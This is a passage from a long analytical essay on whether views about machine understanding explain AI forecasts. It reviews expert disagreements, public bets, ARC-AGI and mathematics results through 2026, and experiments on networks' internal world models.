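Two groups with very different expectations of AI tried something similar in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November, Carlini and the two groups published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

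All of them expected AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also thought AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, a system couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently.

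Their forecasts differ on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations and work on its own at least as well as the best people. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group gave several reasons for their different forecasts. They agreed that a high benchmark score overstates how useful a system will be at work, but disagreed about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that strong AGI would require a long period of real-world feedback, which would limit the pace of progress, and that adoption would be slow. The *AI 2027* group expected progress to accelerate once AI could do AI research. The group also thought developers would probably fix the mundane failures within ten years,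 while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

Nobody in either group cited machine understanding, or the lack of it, as a reason. They had in effect applied Chalmers's method by stating their disagreement without the word "understanding", and they still disagreed widely. Their disagreement still involved some of what the word covers. Generalising to new situations is close to functional understanding, and the expectation of rare but spectacular errors resembles Mitchell and Krakauer's persistent-error claim. But no one needed to decide whether a system feels anything or whether its words refer to the world.

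This evidence covers five forecasters and the colleague who brought them together, and it comes from an essay written to set out what they had in common. None of them is a leading sceptic whose doubts about AI rest on its lack of understanding. Bender or Marcus might have refused to sign the paragraph about benchmarks, or might have signed it and said that benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

### Optimism as a common cause

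The metasurvey is therefore the only one of these sources that directly links beliefs about understanding to expectations of AI, but the two could be correlated without either causing the other. For example, a group of 200 researchers might contain 100 who are optimistic about the technology in general and 100 who are pessimistic. Each optimist might have an 80 per cent chance of saying that models can understand and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of expecting AGI from current methods. For each pessimist, both chances might be 20 per cent.

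| | Models can understand, AGI expected | Models can understand, AGI not expected | Models can't understand, AGI expected | Models can't understand, AGI not expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 optimists | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 pessimists | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| All 200 | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

Of the 100 researchers who say that models can understand, 68 expect AGI, compared with 32 of the 100 who say that models can't. The correlation is 0.36, about the size of those in the metasurvey. But 80 per cent of optimists expect AGI whether they say that models can understand (64 out of 80) or can't (16 out of 20), so persuading an optimist that models can't understand would not change the forecast.

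Some of the metasurvey's results fit this explanation. When Michael and colleagues looked for groups of answers that varied together, the largest group included the belief that models could understand, the belief that the field doesn't focus too much on scale, and a lack of concern about the carbon footprint of training. No theory of understanding implies anything about carbon emissions, though someone who thinks large models achieve little may object more to the electricity they use. In the United States, 61 per cent thought that a text-only model could understand, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, although the arguments are the same in both places.

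However, geography alone can't explain the correlation of 0.42. In a simple model where one cause produces all of it, the cause's correlations with the two beliefs must multiply to 0.42, which they would if each were about 0.65. Living in the United States has a correlation of only 0.22 with the belief about understanding, and no demographic category has one stronger than 0.25 with any answer, so country could contribute at most 0.22 × 0.25, or 0.055. A general attitude towards large models or membership of a camp could correlate strongly enough with both beliefs to explain it.

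In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two camps of this kind, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers were also much more inclined than academics to agree that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 2.40, though the survey included only about ten of them. They may have learned this view from colleagues or chosen the job because they already held it.

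People's forecasts can also influence what they believe about understanding. Someone who expects models to do everything people do may conclude that such models would have to understand. But some researchers probably do base their forecasts on their views about understanding. Someone who thinks language models can't understand because they lack explicit grammar has good reason to think the field's hardest problems will require explicit grammar, which would help to explain the correlation of −0.38.

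Asking people separately about felt and functional understanding would help distinguish these explanations. Believing that AI systems have functional understanding gives people a good reason to expect higher test scores, but believing that they have felt understanding gives little reason to. If both beliefs were equally associated with optimistic forecasts, a general attitude would be the more likely cause. Højer and colleagues have part of the necessary data, because 63 per cent of their respondents selected consciousness as something current models lack, and the same people said what they expected of future systems.

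An experiment would be better still. Field asked experts to rate statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. A researcher could do the same with passages for and against functional understanding, and also ask for a dated forecast of capability before and after. If readers changed their minds about understanding but kept their forecasts, those forecasts would not depend on their beliefs about understanding.

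## How dated forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics turned out

People on both sides have published forecasts about AI for years, and the outcomes of many are now known. The most relevant forecasts concern failures that critics blamed on a lack of understanding. Sceptics can use such failures to predict limits if they persist as models improve, but a forecaster who relied on failures that disappear within a year or two will have been too pessimistic.

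### Frogs, dry cleaning and grape juice

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three more join, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same with GPT-3. In one of their stories, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus blamed the lack of a world model. He expected that fixing such errors would take a different approach and not just a larger model, but he gave no date for this forecast.

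*My Bet* (2022), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a common cycle. Someone releases an impressive system, and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger system then succeeds at those tasks, and the critic finds new ones that it fails. GPT-3 handled most of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and later versions of GPT-3 handled many of those that the original GPT-3 had failed.

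A critic's list of failures exaggerates the next model's progress, though, because it includes only questions the older model got wrong. If two models each answer 60 per cent of everyday questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the second will correctly answer about 12 of 20 questions that the first got wrong, despite being no better overall. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a fair comparison still needs questions chosen without regard to whether the older model got them wrong.

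Publishing the questions also puts them, and usually the right answers, into the text that later models learn from. A model could memorize that there are seven frogs on the log in Marcus's question and still be unable to solve the same problem about newts on a rock. Changing the animals and the numbers tests for this, and today's leading models easily do sums of this kind with any animals. Memorization therefore can't be the main reason that these particular failures went away.

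### A moved table and a raven with a key

In January 2022, Yann LeCun forecast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed. Little more than a year later, chatbots were answering the question correctly. The forecast had no deadline, but LeCun had said "never", so a single success by a text-trained model was enough to refute it. He had also weakened his own premise that no text explains this, because he explained the example on a popular podcast and people quoted it online. But a model that had only memorised the quotation would have trouble with a variation such as a cup on a moving tray.

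Alexander's bet was about image generators, which in 2022 could draw a raven, a woman and a key but often mixed up which object belonged where. A reader called Vitor argued that truly solving this problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human abilities. Alexander thought larger models would solve it. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model given ten attempts at each prompt could draw at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail.

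In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the bet using Google's Imagen, but he withdrew the claim after readers disputed the pictures. In July 2025 he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms. Vitor's scepticism about the first claim held up better than his reason for betting against Alexander, because nobody thinks GPT-4o had general human abilities.

The bet's terms required little reliability. If a model gets a scene right in only one image out of five, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Such a model would win the whole bet about 99 times in 100. Alexander's win is therefore evidence against a fixed limit on models' ability to compose pictures, but it is consistent with a sceptic's weaker prediction that some errors would persist.

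### Three versions of the ARC test

François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, tested his 2019 forecast that systems would fail at new tasks when given few examples. In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, with the slogan "Scale is not enough". People with no special training could solve all of its tasks. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by trying things.

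| Version | Released | Early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best entry in the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 100% with extra memory (GPT-6.2 Astra); 81.2% on the standard set-up (Claude Fable 5.2) |

OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI about five years after its release. On the second version, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent after 16 months, according to ARC Prize. On the third, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent in under six months, with extra memory. A forecast that treated a low score on a new version as a sign of a lasting limit would have been proved wrong sooner each time.

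It is less clear whether the slogan about scale was wrong. Programs in the 2026 competition had to run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The entries relied on symbolic reasoning and adapting to each puzzle while solving it. Another program, with only 76 million parameters, scored almost 36 per cent on a public version. These results suggest new methods mattered a great deal, as ARC Prize had said they would, but they arrived sooner than the slogan might lead a forecaster to expect.

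The organisers keep the test puzzles private, but models can still train on similar ones, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The training data for Google's Gemini 3 evidently included a lot of ARC material. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize reported that the model's reasoning named the puzzles' colours correctly, even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

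ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency directly, by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people took when they first played the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The score is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, but it counts only experience gained during the game. His formula also divides by everything the player learned beforehand, which for Astra is an enormous and undisclosed amount. By the full formula, Astra could be a much less efficient learner than a person who needs twice as many actions.

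### Memory, notes and explicit rules

Scores on the games also depend heavily on a model's harness, the software that passes it observations and carries out its moves. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The score tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense it when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official set-up.

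The original score was low in large part because the model had to play with most of its previous thinking erased, which would hurt a person too. A sceptic could easily have blamed a missing world model. Newer models still do worse under this restriction. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent when it can carry its reasoning forward and 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figures are 97.5 and 49.8 per cent.

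Another harness did add something Marcus had long asked for. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and then use the program to plan their moves. Two Claude models used this way reached 99 per cent on the public games with no change to their parameters. The scoring rule raised their result slightly, because a stronger model replayed any game that scored below 80 and the higher score counted. But the improvement over the 13 per cent that Sol had scored alone on the same games is far too large for this rule to explain.

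This result supports Marcus's view, since people designed a harness that made the models build explicit world models, and performance rose sharply. His claim that developers would have to add world models by hand looks weaker after September. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. The extra memory that raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent contained none of the games' rules. Good play does seem to require something like a world model, as Marcus argued, but it seems that training can produce one.

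### A mathematician concedes early

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was arguing online that people were exaggerating what AI could do. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers who had corrected the Chinchilla formula, proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, an AI model could produce number theory papers on its own that Litt judged as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. At those stakes, the bet made sense for Litt only if he put his chance of losing below 25 per cent (250 / 1,000).

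Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months later. No AI-written paper had appeared in the *Annals*, but on 1 August OpenAI had announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems, and Litt now expected a paper of that standard very soon. His concession is therefore a revised forecast, not yet an outcome. But Litt both judged the bet and was a party to it, and he gave up money he could have kept for years.

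Litt explained that the models already "knew everything" in 2025, and that a person with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he inferred that they lacked some abilities. He still thinks that inference was correct, but he was wrong about what it implied, because some of the missing abilities proved easier to acquire than he expected and others proved unnecessary. Models still lack many of the skills that mathematicians use, he said, but some of their other skills are so far beyond people's that "they can substitute for the missing ones".

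If Litt is right, a sceptic can be correct that a system lacks an ability and still get the forecast wrong. A sceptic who infers a limit from a missing ability also has to show that the system has no other way to do the task. For example, a model that can't identify the promising approach to a problem might still solve it by trying 1,000 approaches.

Litt also expected that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now says that is "definitely not true", and that models' high-quality work covers a fairly small sliver of mathematics. Substitution may explain this unevenness, since breadth of knowledge and tireless searching help much more with some problems than with others. So when a model reaches expert level on one problem, a forecaster has less reason to expect the same on the next problem than they would with a person.

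### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is about how closely the primes match what chance would produce. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, we would expect about 78,627 primes among the first million numbers. There are 78,498. The difference is 129, while the square root of a million is 1,000. The hypothesis implies that, as one counts further, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number reached.

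Scott Aaronson recounts that at dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in the autumn. The full hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie less than 1/2 from the line, and the autumn proof showed that they lie at most 3/8 from it.

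Most forecasters had expected such an important result to take much longer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had predicted such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

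Training data can't have contained the answer to an open problem, so memorisation is a much weaker objection here than for puzzles and prompts. Claude could still draw on what mathematicians had written about related problems, but mathematicians could draw on the same work.

Lean may have mattered more, because it rejects every invalid step. Suppose a model finds a correct argument for a step in one attempt out of ten. If it can make 50 attempts and a checker discards the bad ones, its chance of getting the step right is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. The finished proof contains no errors even if the model is as error-prone as its critics say. This is another case of substitution, but it works only where a checker exists. That is why Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to other fields. Aaronson notes that none of the AI results with Lean certificates has needed a retraction,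 while several without them have.

The proof's length also suggests that Claude did not work as a mathematician would. Landymore puts it at 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical form, and quotes Alpöge as betting that most of it is unnecessary. Alpöge had first said it was over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke.

Some critics replied that nobody had gained any understanding from it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that proving a theorem has nearly always required someone to grasp the ideas that make it true, which others could then share and build on. A machine can check each step of a formal proof without anyone grasping those ideas. They want mathematicians to reserve the word "proof" for something people can understand.

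De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is about what people understand, which is separate from any limit on what AI systems can do. If they and Alpöge set aside the word "proof", they could agree that the code passes the checkers and that no one can follow it. They would still disagree about what mathematics is for. That question matters a great deal to mathematicians, but its answer doesn't change the chance that a model will settle the next conjecture. Lean lets a later proof use any theorem it has already checked, so models can build on results that nobody can read. If they couldn't, the answer might affect that chance. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years working out the ideas for themselves, and wonders how many more such results will arrive in the meantime.

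### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus's own bet covers much more than mathematics. It grew out of earlier offers, including one to Elon Musk about whether AGI would arrive by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk didn't accept, but on 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a smaller bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If judges decide that AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

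On those terms, Brundage would need a 91 per cent chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who answered Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 | What a judge would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Leading models can take video as input and answer questions about it | Tests on films with no reviews yet, where inventing a scene counts as failure |
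| 2. Do the same for a new novel | Models can read a whole novel at once | The same kind of test, with questions that go beyond the literal text |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Models write fluent biographies | Fact-checking of every statement over many obituaries |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Success with fast, realistic games as well as small turn-based ones |
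| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can look up every citation | A long run of good briefs with no invented case; courts have punished lawyers for these since 2023 |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Claude and Alpöge produced 17.4 million lines of checked Lean | Ordinary software, where no checker knows exactly what a non-expert wanted |
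| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | Fluent long-form writing | Critics' judgement that the books are that good |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Fluent scripts | The same, for films |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Proofs of famous conjectures | A ruling on whether mathematics counts, and on how much people helped |
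| 10. Turn arbitrary written proofs into formal ones | Large formal proofs produced with AI | Success on 20 papers out of 20 |

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". He mentioned that AI systems still make things up and don't write prize-winning novels. A system that invents facts would fail tasks 1, 3 and 5 however well it did everything else, so his count depends largely on the claim that AI systems still make things up.

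The bet uses a more generous standard than "solved". A task counts if judges decide it is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. By that standard "approximately zero" looks too low. Reading novels seems clearly feasible, and the Metaculus forecasters had already given a 99 per cent chance that AI would manage it before 2030.

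The count looks least secure for task 10. De Toffoli and Duede write that formalising complicated proofs was practically impossible until recently, and describe the current output of AI-written formal proofs as a tsunami. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the matter, because Alpöge and Claude were producing a new argument and task 10 is to translate other people's. A translator has to fill the gaps that mathematicians leave for one another and state the right theorem, and Lean can't check whether the theorem stated is the one intended. After Litt raised concerns about the original wording, he and Davis worked out an easier test on 20 papers that quote only results already in formal libraries, or nearly so. A system must still get all 20 right to pass, and one that succeeds with 95 per cent of papers has only a 36 per cent chance of doing that (0.95²⁰).

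Task 6 is similarly demanding. To have a 90 per cent chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake, a system can make only about one mistake per 95,000 lines on average.

Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it does all the others, it must also do at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9. Marcus could therefore be wrong about seven tasks and still win the bet. The mathematical results of late 2026 have made it more plausible that task 9 will be met, but a judge could reasonably refuse to count them, because Alpöge guided Claude for months and mathematicians dispute how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, also said with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and his later count implies that he was right.

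### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Bets between well-known people are a small and odd sample. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

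| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
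| A prize-level open problem in mathematics | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. He blames some of his errors on how he extrapolated. Suppose scores on a test rise from 2 per cent to 4 in a year. Adding two points a year gives a forecast of 12 per cent after another four years, while doubling the score each year gives 64. Todd found that progress had been closer to doubling, at least until scores neared the top. A forecaster can correct that mistake without deciding whether the models understand mathematics.

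Another of Todd's errors resembles a sceptic's argument. He suspected a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers someone already knows and having new insights, so he gave little weight to FrontierMath when he thought about open problems. Either the gap turned out to be small or, as Litt would say, models found a way round it.

Most of the people in Todd's comparison gave no reasons, so their errors don't show that doubts about understanding made anyone too pessimistic. Some may have expected the pace of 2023 to continue. The comparison does show that a forecaster would have done badly by assuming that published forecasts, including the revenue forecasts Todd also scored, were too optimistic.

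Proponents, by contrast, have forecast progress too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He cited the growth in computing hardware dedicated to AI, which he thought was increasing tenfold every nine months or so, and many breakthroughs in software. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise it to $10 million. Musk didn't reply to Marcus, and 2025 ended without such a system.

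The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by a much smaller margin. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measures they had forecast numerically were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to 75 per cent in July. Todd estimates 70 to 90 per cent and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked.

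Proponents did much worse on an anonymous scorecard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled forecasts, including Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become obsolete and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. But it covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five forecasts is a very small sample.

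At the end of August 2026, Musk made a new forecast that AI will be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, the deadline for the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Their list of tasks leaves out physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Brundage will win if Musk is right this time.

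## Experiments that separate good test scores from an accurate internal model

Todd could have improved his benchmark forecasts just by fitting a better curve, but fitted curves help less when the questions change. Researchers have trained real systems that differ much as the imaginary programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION do. Their experiments test whether systems with similar scores but different internal models behave differently on unfamiliar problems, which may be a crux for Nora and Tom.

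### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to give directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. Each training example had a start, a destination and a list of compass directions leading from one to the other. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be fastest if traffic slowed some streets, and a third from random walks around the city. On trips that weren't in their training data, the networks gave valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one on 97 per cent of trips.

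Two standard checks suggested that the networks had learned the street map. First, the next direction they gave was nearly always a legal turn. Second, a probe, which is a simple program trained to read some fact off a network's internal activity, could identify which intersection a route had reached in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Legal moves are weaker evidence of an accurate internal model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and remembers nothing will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

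They therefore looked at whole sequences of turns. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same onward routes are open from both, so a network with an accurate map should treat them alike. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes got 0.10 and the one trained on random walks got 0.50. They also tested whether the networks gave different onward routes from different places. The random-walk network was almost perfect on this second test, and the other two did badly.

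Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa describes getting "one map of Manhattan" after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn.

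A passenger might not care about the network's map as long as its directions were good, so the researchers added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and had the network continue from there. They made sure that a route to the destination always remained.

| Trained on | Same-place test | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
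|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Although its success rate fell only from 99 to 69 per cent, the network seems to have failed on nearly every trip with even one detour. The shortest-route training examples averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of trips would have no detour (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), which is close to the share that succeeded.

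This experiment is good evidence that networks with similar scores can perform very differently on new problems. It is less clear that the internal map made the difference. The random-walk network trained on about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network and had more parameters. Size alone can't explain its success, since the traffic network was just as large and also failed. But random walks include many places that no sensible driver would pass through, so detours differ less from that network's training data. Tom could have predicted which network would cope from the training data, without considering internal maps.

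The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. The researchers also gave language models seating puzzles. With three people and three seats, "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "Bob is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3", so a model should accept any further statement after both or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a full set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from its score, but the result shows that the problem wasn't confined to small networks.

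### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar experiment with planets. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many things that aren't planets. Would a network trained to predict orbits find the law, or only the ellipses?

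The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed. They ran this search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all absurd. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

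The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to guess what the numbers meant. The test also covered only five solar systems.

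Vafa and colleagues measured how far each of several Othello networks relied on the state of the board when learning something new, and compared this with how well it learned to answer questions such as which colour had more pieces. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 and conclude that networks that rely on the board adapt better to new tasks. However, they give the correlations without plus or minus signs. The correlations for accuracy, recalculated from the scores in the paper, are the same size but negative, so networks with better scores on the measure adapted worse. One network that had never trained on Othello games has an extreme score and produces much of the effect. This part of the study therefore doesn't support the claim that the measure predicts success on new tasks.

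The same scores show that training on games did help the networks, since all five types learned all three new tasks better after it. For the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces rose from 75 to 96 per cent. The networks seem to have learned part of the board. When the researchers had one reconstruct a position, the reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves.

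A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that the failure to learn gravity came largely from how the researchers had set up the network. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that position 3,000 is next to position 3,001. It only partly succeeded, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

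They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Its internal activity closely matched the force of gravity when it could use only the last two, and matched the dimensions of the ellipse when it could use the last 100. So a standard type of network could learn either Newton's approach or Kepler's.

The network that used ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the errors in individual points. Its internal model was further from the physical cause but better suited to the predictions it had to make. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike anything in its training data. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since adding a second sun would make the orbits non-elliptical without changing the law of gravity. A forecaster who learns that a system "has no concept of gravity"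 therefore still has to work out whether its future tasks require one.

### When memorising gives way to a rule

The taxi networks differed in their training data as well as in their internal maps. A cleaner comparison uses one network at two points in its training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small networks could learn their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. With enough further training, the score on new examples could rise to perfect. The training score didn't predict this improvement because it was already near its maximum.

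Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changed. Their networks learned addition on a clock face, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. The clock in a typical version has 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 is 37, which is 150 minus 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and a network that only memorises the ones in its training data can't work out the rest.

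After the change, the network did the sums by rotation. Each number corresponds to an angle, and each step of 1 adds 360 / 113, or about 3.186, degrees. So 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. Dividing 117.9 by 3.186 gives 37. The real network combines several rotations at different speeds, but the principle is the same, and the method works for sums that were not in its training data.

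The network changed more gradually on the inside than its sudden improvement on new sums suggested. Nanda and colleagues describe three phases, in which the network memorises its examples, gradually develops the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and then removes those answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the parts responsible for the general method appear before the sharp improvement on new sums.

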